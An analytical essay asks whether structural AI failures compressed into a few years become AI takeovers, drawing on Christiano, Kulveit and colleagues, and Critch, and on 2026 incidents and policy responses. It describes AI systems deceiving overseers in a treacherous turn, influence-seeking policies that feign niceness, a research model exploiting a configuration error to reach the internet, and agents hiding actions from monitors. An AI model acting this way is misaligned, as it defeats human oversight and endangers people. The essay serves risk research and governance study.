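# Do structural AI failures that unfold in a few years turn into AI takeovers?

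## Structural failure, takeover, and the claim that speed makes them one

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI describe two broad ways people might lose control of their future. In a takeover, AI systems seize control that people did not intend to give them and can no longer take back. In a structural failure, incentives and relations among many actors produce the catastrophe, and no one actor is its main cause. For example, firms might automate because their rivals do, and officials might rely on systems they cannot check, so that people lose control through decisions that seemed reasonable to whoever made them. Both are forms of loss of control, which includes every case in which people can no longer steer or stop AI systems, whether the systems seized control or people handed it over.

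People used to describe takeovers as quick and structural failures as taking decades. But many people now expect takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, to last a few years at most. (Takeoff is called fast or slow depending on its length.) They describe structural failure on the same schedule, with the same mechanisms operating over a few years or months instead of decades. We can call this retelling compression. It is not obvious that a structural failure this fast is still different from a takeover.

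### The stories

The classic takeover centres on a single AI system. Chin (2025) describes a compact version, called sudden loss of control, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. A system rapidly reaches superintelligence, perhaps by repeatedly improving its own design, and then carries out plans that end in catastrophe. The argument rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so it need not be benign. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system will seek them. Chin observes that people who make this argument seldom spell out the physical steps, and present catastrophe as the default result of building such a system.

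The system in this story is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, it prepares in secret, behaves well while it is weak, and turns on people once it can win. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The resulting world is unipolar, with one dominant power. A multipolar world has several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, none of them dominant.

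In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how he expected things to go wrong if researchers never learn to build AI that tries to do what people want. He doubted that failure would take the form of a malicious machine surprising its creators, and offered his account as a more realistic picture. The account has two parts and is multipolar, like the researcher Andrew Critch's later stories of automated companies.

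Part I starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crimes versus reducing actual crimes, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources. People set AI systems to pursue the measurable goal in each pair, and for a while this also advances the real one. Later the two diverge, as companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing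 them, and legislators pass laws that only look as if they help.

People notice the problems and respond by improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses. Eventually these fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and the work passes to systems that also learn by trial and error. States that sharply slow AI down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people still disagree about whether anything is wrong, since people really do get richer for a time, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper".

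Part II adds AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through huge numbers of policies (rules for behaviour) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well once it understands its situation, because good performance is how an AI system earns trust and a larger role. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would find such policies, but he was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He took some comfort because training changes successful policies a little at a time, and might settle on roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from having a different one. If training does produce influence-seekers, developers will struggle to remove them, because an influence-seeker's best strategy is to seem nice when developers give more power to systems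 that seem nice.

At first such systems are useful and look harmless, though occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a correlated failure. Correlated action means that many systems do the same thing, without communicating, because they share a design, training or incentive. In coordinated action, systems adjust to one another by communicating or by reasoning about each other. Once society could not recover from a correlated failure, influence-seeking systems have less reason to keep behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few of them fail, their failures disrupt others, and by the end of the cascade people have permanently lost control. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also allows for a bloodless version, in which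 military leaders issue an order one day and find that nothing happens.

Part II has features of both categories. It follows a long build-up of dependence among many actors, as in a structural failure, and ends with AI systems holding power against people's will, as in a takeover. Christiano calls it a rapid phase transition out of the world of part I. He sees no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the measure.

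In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control gradually, without the abrupt takeover of earlier discussions or any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. As AI becomes more competitive in one role after another, these systems need people less and face much less pressure to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one domain make losses in the others worse. In the end people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive. Aligning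 each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

### The claim, in three senses

The contrast between these stories weakens when events unfold quickly. The stronger claim at issue is that a structural failure that unfolds in a few years or months is indistinguishable from a sudden loss of control to AI systems acting together.

The claim that speed makes structural failure and takeover one could mean that they look alike to the people who live through them, that they have the same causes, or that they need the same remedies. None of these implies the others. A house fire caused by bad wiring looks much like arson from the street, and the fire brigade responds to both in the same way, but rewiring the house prevents only the first.

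The claim is fairly convincing as a description of how the two failures would look. Christiano concedes that the immediate consequences of his cascade might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary breakdown of a brittle system, or from a war, since many people may side with the AI systems. He says the difference appears later, because people can clean up after a normal accident, but after this one they would face influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. An observer might therefore be unable to classify the event as it happens but find it easy a year later, when the answer would be of little use.

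One rough way to test whether two failures have the same cause is to suppose that every AI system faithfully pursues the goals of whoever runs it. This would rule out the classic takeover, unless a person orders it, but not the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would also rule out Part I of Christiano's story, even though it involves no coup. He presents it as a consequence of failing to solve alignment, and things go wrong because the systems pursue the measure and not what people meant by it. Christiano's account and Kulveit's both look structural, and people often mention them together, but they differ on whether better-aligned AI would help. Anyone making a claim about structural failure therefore has to specify which kind they mean.

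Speed also changes what a catastrophe scenario has to explain. If the catastrophe takes decades, the scenario needs a reason why firms and governments keep deploying dangerous systems despite years of warnings, and that reason is usually competition. A takeover within weeks doesn't need one, because nobody has time to respond, but it requires AI systems capable enough to win from a weak starting position. A structural failure compressed into a few years can be explained by either competition or lack of time. To the extent that it depends on lack of time, it shares a cause with the takeover scenario, and the two begin to merge in more than appearance.

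The two differ more clearly in their remedies, at least in theory. For sudden loss of control, Chin places the main measures upstream, with the developer, who should halt when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which is what people want from it. Most of the work is therefore downstream, in managing how society adopts the technology and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. Different institutions would have to do these two jobs, and a further argument is needed to show that a shorter timescale would make the same institution responsible for both.

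The writers who come closest to the claim do not state it outright. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes closest on timing. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he warns that "gradual" here means gradual compared with the standard takeover, and that the process does not involve many years. He reports that Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reads the paper the same way and thinks the process could take perhaps 5 to 10 years.

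Mowshowitz adds that the point of no return, after which people can no longer recover control, could come even sooner. It may fall long before the final harm. He cites the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away but extinction 10 to 20 years away, because robotics is hard. These are informal estimates, not based on a model, by people who already take the risk very seriously. They do show that adherents of the gradual story no longer think of it as slow.

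Mowshowitz expects the whole process to take only a few years, but he still treats structural failure and takeover as distinct. He divides the problem into a phase 1, in which people must align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and a phase 2, in which they must stay in control of a world full of AI systems more capable than they are. He places disempowerment in phase 2 and says it does not require the systems to be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. He thinks the economist Tyler Cowen misread the paper by assuming that the threat must come from AI systems coordinating with one another.

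Christiano went further in an exchange under his own essay, agreeing that a robot takeover follows soon after part I, perhaps on the order of a year later. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, had complained that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize the world in these scenarios; a Vox journalist had taken part I to end in human irrelevance and a breakdown of society. Christiano accepted much of this and called part I misleading in that respect. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive shortly before an explosive acceleration of technology, so the period in part I might look brief to an outside observer. If people are dismantling the solar system for energy in 2050, he said, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. Shulman thought the intermediate stage was unstable in any case, because people either still have fairly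 well-aligned AI and use it to repair the damage, or have lost the power to reverse things and slide to near-total loss of control.

This brings the two events closer together without making them one. Christiano wrote about the earlier period because he thought it held the last chances to change the outcome, which would already be settled by the time there were robot armies. If he is right, compression makes structural failure the early stage of a takeover, when remedies still work. In a later remark, quoted by a commenter under the essay, he comes closer to saying that the causes are the same. He treats catastrophic versions of part I as a subset, or perhaps another framing, of misaligned power-seeking, and regards power-seeking as the main way the damage becomes permanent. Taken at face value, that would make part I a description of how a takeover begins. It would not cover the disempowerment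 that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since their argument doesn't depend on a power-seeking system.

In the same essay, Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations start to resemble the stereotype he was arguing against, because AI doesn't spread widely first. The basic problems stay essentially the same but play out inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. If so, the story loses much of what made it structural (the many firms, the competing states, the slow growth of dependence) but keeps the technical problem of systems that pursue the wrong measure or seek influence.

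### Where the merger is only verbal

Some of the convergence comes from how "takeover" is defined and would exist at any speed. One broad definition, in use since 2021, covers any outcome in which AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Part I of Christiano's story meets this definition, although no AI system in it seizes power. If one asks instead what abilities AI systems would need to seize power, part I requires none, because people delegate more and more until they have lost control. The same events then count as a loss of control without a takeover. Eisenpress (2024) also uses the word broadly in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an introduction on the Future of Life Institute's website, by asking whether an AI takeover could happen gradually.

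"Loss of control" is no better defined. The term appears in law and regulation, including California's Senate Bill 53, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds too little support for any common and clear definition, in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The definitions in use mostly describe an end state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, refers to AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), tightens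 the last condition by requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Definitions like these apply equally well to AI systems seizing power and to people carelessly delegating to them over a decade.

The distinction between active and passive loss of control does separate structural failure from takeover. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) credits this distinction to the 2025 edition of Bengio's report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' judgement. In active loss of control, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. The paper covers only active cases that involve power-seeking, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.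 That comparison is between individual systems, so it does not show that a passive loss of control across a whole economy would be easier to reverse.

Structural failure differs from takeover in how control is lost, whatever the speed. A government that hands its decisions to AI systems over six months has lost control passively, just as it would have over thirty years. Anyone who claims that speed erases the difference must therefore show either that fast delegation turns into active resistance by the AI systems, or that the difference stops mattering to the people who have to respond.

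Official documents treat the boundary differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both kinds under one heading and adds gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, citing Kulveit and colleagues. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report describes the active kind. It files loss of control under malfunctions and connects it with systems that can evade oversight and execute long-term plans, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

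The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents evidence relevant to a passive loss of control outside its discussion of "loss of control", in its chapters on the labour market and on human autonomy. One study found that clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided three months after they began working with AI support. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These are small effects in narrow tasks and fall far short of a civilisation losing control, but both studies measured people ceding judgement to AI.

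*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes furthest in separating structural failure from takeover. On its account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance when AI degrades the information they use to make decisions. Nobody then has control. A failure of that kind would be frightening if it happened within a month, but it still would not be a takeover in any sense that requires someone or something to take control.

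Chin likewise separates sudden from gradual loss by more than speed. Sudden loss involves a single agent and a linear chain from cause to harm, while gradual loss involves many agents and non-linear feedback and cascades, so no one agent accounts for the result. Chin's historical parallel for sudden loss is the Chilean coup of 1973. The parallel for gradual loss is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour.

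Although the crash lasted only half an hour, Chin treats it as an example of gradual failure because the move to automated high-frequency trading, which made it possible, had taken years. The build-up and the collapse can therefore happen at different speeds, and the compression discussed here shortens the build-up. A compressed structural failure would involve many agents, follow a non-linear course and arrive suddenly. Chin's scheme has no row for that combination, and part II of Christiano's story doesn't fit the existing rows either.

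The share of AI risk that comes from takeovers depends on how "takeover" is defined, as a 2021 survey shows. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among several scenarios. On average, the respondents gave 16 per cent to the superintelligence scenario, 18 per cent to part I of Christiano's story and 16 per cent to part II. War and misuse received 26 per cent and other scenarios 25, though some of the "other" answers were variations on the first three. Of those three, only part I doesn't involve a seizure of power. If it counts as a takeover, these three scenarios make up about half of the risk as the researchers saw it. If only a seizure of power counts, the share drops to about a third.

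## What a shorter timescale does to the chances of correction

Every story of structural failure includes firms, regulators and voters who could have stopped it. They see AI systems misbehave, or notice their own influence shrinking, and the catastrophe happens only if they do too little before the point of no return. They have to fall short repeatedly if the failure takes decades, but perhaps only once if it takes three years.

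### Why a slow failure needs more explaining

Anyone who argues for a slow takeover has to explain why years of warnings changed nothing. A sudden takeover requires only one or two bad decisions, to build the system and perhaps to release it. The slow scenario therefore assumes an ineffective response instead of a rapid gain in capability.

The clearer the warnings are, the stronger the incentives must be for people to keep deploying AI. Part I of Christiano's story contains few visible disasters, so moderate incentives are enough. In Critch's Production Web, automated companies link up over several years into an economy that people cannot steer. The signs that people are losing control are obvious, so the incentives must be very strong.

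A structural failure that unfolds faster can happen even if the systems involved are easier to correct. In the flash economy scenario, developers share the technology behind highly capable automated organisations, which then spread within months. Each system might be fairly easy to correct on its own, but people have no opportunity to agree on the corrections and apply them everywhere.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the timescale can matter. A correction cycle is the time an institution needs to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose a cycle lasts 3 years and each one has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the failure, independently of the others. A failure that takes 30 years has to survive ten cycles, and its chance of doing so is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A failure that takes 3 years has to survive only one cycle, and its chance of doing so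 is 80 per cent.

For the 30-year failure to have the same 80 per cent chance of going uncorrected, each of its ten correction cycles can succeed only about 2.2 per cent of the time, because the tenth root of 0.8 is about 0.978. Anyone who thinks the slow failure is that likely has to explain why institutions would fail in almost 98 attempts out of 100. Competition, captured regulators and diffuse responsibility are supposed to explain this. The 3-year failure only requires institutions to fail four times out of five, which ordinary slowness and confusion can cause.

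In the slow scenario, competition pushes firms and states to adopt AI and keeps them from turning back when they see the results. A shorter timescale makes it much easier to explain why they don't turn back, but something still has to push people into depending on AI, and it has to do so faster.

Assuming that cycles are independent may make slow failures look easier to stop than they are. If the same lobby, or the same fear of a rival state, blocks every attempt, ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Suppose there is an even chance that no correction ever works and an even chance that each cycle works with probability 0.4. The first cycle still has a 0.2 chance of success overall, so the 3-year failure still survives 80 per cent of the time. But the 30-year failure now survives about 50 per cent of the time instead of 11 per cent. People who tell structural stories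 usually believe that the obstacles are lasting, so on their view a shorter timescale matters less than the simple calculation suggests.

The example also treats each cycle as a plain success or failure, while real corrections often work for a time. The dangerous case is one where small repairs fix weaker AI systems but stop working as systems become more capable. If repairs always worked, there would be no disaster, and if they never worked, a series of worsening accidents might frighten people into stopping. But when repairs work at first, each one restores confidence, and people deploy more AI and hand over more decisions until they meet a system that the repairs cannot fix. A 30-year failure can include many corrections that looked successful at the time. A failure that takes a few months leaves little time for this false confidence to build up, so in this respect a shorter timescale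 makes a structural failure less plausible.

### Uneven acceleration

The calculation so far assumes that institutions keep their 3-year cycle while everything else speeds up. If they sped up tenfold as well, a cycle would take less than four months, a 3-year failure would again have to survive ten of them, and its chance of surviving would fall back to 11 per cent. That chance depends only on how fast the failure unfolds relative to how fast institutions work. The same invented numbers give the following results for a failure compressed from 30 years to 3.

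| How much institutions speed up | Cycles within the 3 years | Chance that the failure survives |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 80% |
| Threefold | 3 | 51% |
| Fivefold | 5 | 33% |
| Tenfold | 10 | 11% |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same point about history in general. They expect AI that can do research to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They calculate that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched the human total. But it is hard to speed up the way people think, learn and talk to one another, so history might take a different course than it would if every process accelerated equally.

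They illustrate the problem by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its real pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

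Required procedures can be as hard to speed up as people. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice before its advisory committees meet. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The delay came during the pandemic emergency, when nearly everyone involved wanted to go faster.

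Their case for uneven acceleration rests on thought experiments and anecdotes like these, and they don't measure how much institutions can speed up. They also don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They expect human brains and institutional calendars to remain the bottleneck, though AI advisers might help people decide more quickly. Even if an institution learned to work three times as fast, which would be remarkable, the table shows that the compressed failure would still escape correction about half the time.

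Some kinds of correction could still work on a shorter timescale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the shape of takeoff, discusses methods in which less capable AI systems supervise slightly more capable ones. If capability grew without sudden jumps, these methods might work even in a takeoff that took little calendar time, because each system would have a supervisor almost as capable as itself. The essay nevertheless treats elapsed time as more important than the presence of jumps. A commenter disagreed, arguing that jumps determine which research approaches can work at all and that elapsed time hardly affects this. Both may be right, about different kinds of correction. A shorter timescale weakens public institutions more than it weakens engineers, because a parliament needs calendar time whatever the shape of progress, while an automated supervisor mostly needs the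 next system not to be too far ahead of it.

Slow institutions also slow down the failure. Another commenter under the essay pointed out that an AI system that diagnoses patients in a laboratory is a long way from one that every hospital uses, because bureaucracy takes time. A structural failure depends on such adoption, since people lose control by handing over their work and decisions, whereas a single superintelligent system might not. If institutions could not speed up at all, they could not correct the failure within three years, but it could not run its course in that time either. For it to do so uncorrected, institutions would have to adopt AI quickly and correct problems slowly. This may well describe many real institutions, because a manager can buy access to an AI system in an afternoon, while a rule about such systems takes consultation and votes. But it is an extra assumption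 that the arithmetic alone doesn't support.

### Which clock to count by

The number of cycles also depends on where one stops counting. Davidad estimates 10 to 20 years before extinction, which is enough for three to six complete 3-year cycles. With a 0.2 chance of correction per cycle, the failure would have a 26 to 51 per cent chance of persisting through all of them. He estimates only 1 to 5 years before an irrecoverable loss of control, which he expects to come through economic competition or AI systems' psychological hold on people. That is enough for at most one complete cycle, so the failure would have at least an 80 per cent chance of persisting.

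Correction has to happen before the earlier deadline, but the later one, the date of the physical harm, is easier to see. A government that plans by the later date might believe it has four more attempts after the first has failed, when it has none. So even a failure that takes twenty years from start to finish can be compressed, in that it leaves little time for correction.

The earlier deadline is also hard to locate. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats the loss of control as at least partly a continuum, along which people gradually run out of plausible ways to recover. He thinks it possible that the point of no return had already passed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model for anyone to download, because humanity might no longer have any way out that it was willing to take. If so, no cycles remain before that deadline. But if the loss of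 control is a continuum, a late correction may still recover something, and it is too simple to say that people either survive a cycle or don't.

### The case that people would fight back

The arithmetic keeps institutions' chance of correction at 0.2 in every cycle, however bad things get. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Jedlička examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both accounts rely on reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and include no balancing feedback, in which losses provoke a reaction that reverses them. People in these scenarios lose their jobs, their political influence and perhaps their means of survival without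 a serious fight.

Judging from history, he thinks there would be one. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. In 2023 the American screenwriters' union went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Movements can also grow much faster than the grievances behind them, because what people do depends on how they interpret events. In a bank run, for example, the belief that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail. In the example, the probability of correction may therefore be low for several cycles and then rise sharply.

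Jedlička adds that people can react before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of vastly more capable AI becomes strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern it. If the response starts before the failure does, some correction cycles happen before the three years begin, and people may make more attempts to stop a short failure than its length suggests.

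Jedlička's objection is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues than he implies. They do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. In a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they answer that people might not manage it, because companies that profit from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička also notes that they expect a state with AI-enhanced security forces to prevent revolutions. The disagreement is about how strong the resistance would be, and the historical cases don't settle it. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that societies which escaped earlier technological traps are a biased sample.

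A shorter timescale weakens his argument in one respect and strengthens it in another. He says that his mechanisms may take years or decades to operate, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. If people can no longer reverse a failure after the third year, an uprising in the eighth is too late to stop it. But a change that destroys millions of people's livelihoods within two years is much harder to get used to than the same change over a working lifetime. Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heating water, which applies only when the change is gradual.

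### Whether speed makes correction more likely

A fast failure might therefore face fewer but better attempts to correct it. In the example, the single correction cycle in a 3-year failure would have to succeed about 89 per cent of the time, up from 20, to make that failure as unlikely to survive as the 30-year one.

Climate change and nuclear weapons suggest how a shorter timescale could affect the chances of correction. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at a high level in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions remain a problem today. The damage came long after the profits and fell largely on other people. With nuclear weapons, everyone could see what a small number of bombs had done, the harm would follow the decision almost at once, and leaders knew in advance that a full-scale war would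 be a catastrophe. A shorter timescale makes AI more like nuclear weapons in one of these respects, because the consequences follow a decision sooner. But it doesn't make people sure in advance that a particular deployment will end badly, and the profits still arrive before the harm.

Events in the second half of 2026 are a partial test of whether visible change makes correction more likely. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and other developers, including Anthropic, followed with similar disclosures. The events were sudden, public and easy to understand, so they should have produced a strong response if visibility helps.

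The quickest response came from inside a company. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then made repairs. The company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

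This was a complete correction cycle in less than two weeks, and AI systems did much of the searching. It supports the idea that engineers can keep pace with AI more easily than public institutions can. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, what to repair and when to start again. The pause bound no other developer, and OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. A day earlier, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had described several other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The September escape also came after the July attack, so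 whatever OpenAI repaired over the summer was not enough. That fits the pattern of repairs that each work for a time, although a few months of incidents cannot show where the pattern leads.

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as one page long and voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to accept outside audits and oversight by their boards. An executive order in June, before the Hugging Face disclosure, had set up a scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, which also relied on voluntary cooperation. On 4 October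 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same January date, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates would not be breaking the law.

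The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act without the companies' consent. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the FTC is examining whether they broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and the inquiry will probably cover harm to consumers from AI systems that escape control. The agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the incident cannot have started the investigation, though it may have sped it up. On 1 October, Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations or what enforcement might follow.

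In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The subpoenas require the companies to hand over documents, but not to change how they train or release their models. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws. A court could eventually impose stronger requirements, but filing the suit did not impose any.

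The government's correction cycle takes a little over six months, counting from the disclosure in July to the minimum standards due at the end of January. That is much faster than the 3 years in the invented example. Six such cycles would fit into a 3-year failure, and if each had a 0.2 chance of correcting it, the failure would survive all six only about 26 per cent of the time. This speed is evidence that institutions can accelerate at least somewhat.

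A 0.2 chance of success may be too high for each of these quick cycles. The government saved time by leaving out the slow parts of its usual work, such as legislation and enforceable rules, and those parts would restrain a company that changed its mind. If each of six cycles has about a 3.7 per cent chance of working, the failure still survives 80 per cent of the time. A single episode is not enough to estimate that chance, and a voluntary accord might turn out to be the first step towards something binding. Public, alarming incidents did make the response faster, but by early December they had not produced any new binding limit on how these companies develop AI.

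This evidence fits Jedlička's theory somewhat better than it fits a picture of passive onlookers. Some of the strongest calls for restraint came from people inside the industry and concerned AI that did not exist yet. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. At the end of the month, Keith reports, OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns. Concern about future AI therefore affected behaviour, but not enough to count as a social singularity, which by Jedlička's definition would have to redirect AI development as a whole. These responses are also all American. Jedlička expects the European Union and China to follow different paths, so a weak response in one country does not show that every response will be weak.

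The test covers only part of the structural case, because the incidents that provoked these responses were break-ins and escapes, which resemble active loss of control. The measures that followed deal mainly with that, and none of them limits how many decisions a firm or public agency may hand over to AI. On the day he signed the accord, the president also ordered a revamp of America.gov to let citizens use federal services through an AI chatbot. This was a small and possibly useful step, and nobody treated it as an incident. A whole economy could take similar steps very quickly without any event as alarming as the hacking of a company. Speed alone may therefore do little to make a passive loss of control easier to correct.

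## Competitive pressure when the story takes months

Even a structural failure that takes only months needs something to drive it, and in most of the stories that is competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could end in human extinction, and tells the story at several speeds. Critch thinks the speed makes little difference to the underlying process. His fast stories are a good place to check this, because he wrote them to illustrate the same idea as the slow ones.

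### A process that continues whoever carries it out

Critch calls a process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can walk in front and choose the route, or walk behind and follow. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone. Critch suspects that some routes to an AI catastrophe are similar, in that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not block them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society around it.

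Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, a mechanism that pushes events back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with temperature. Competition to produce more is one such loop. It rewards faster and cheaper ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, eventually including people. Competition can also work in people's favour. He supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation, in which competition would help oversight keep up with the technology.

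Critch tells the story of the Production Web three times to show that it doesn't matter who does what. In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into software that advises managers. The software soon does the managers' jobs, and sometimes the chief executive's, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities trade more and more with one another. Within a few years, most of these firms have retired all their workers with generous packages and replaced them with machines and software.

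The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which deprives regulators of a paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies' well-defended facilities and can't stop the companies. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't.

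In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks and governments try harder to keep up. Some banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on the companies' spending and its benefits to society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the whole system down, but by then a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. No government does it, and this version ends in extinction, like the other two.

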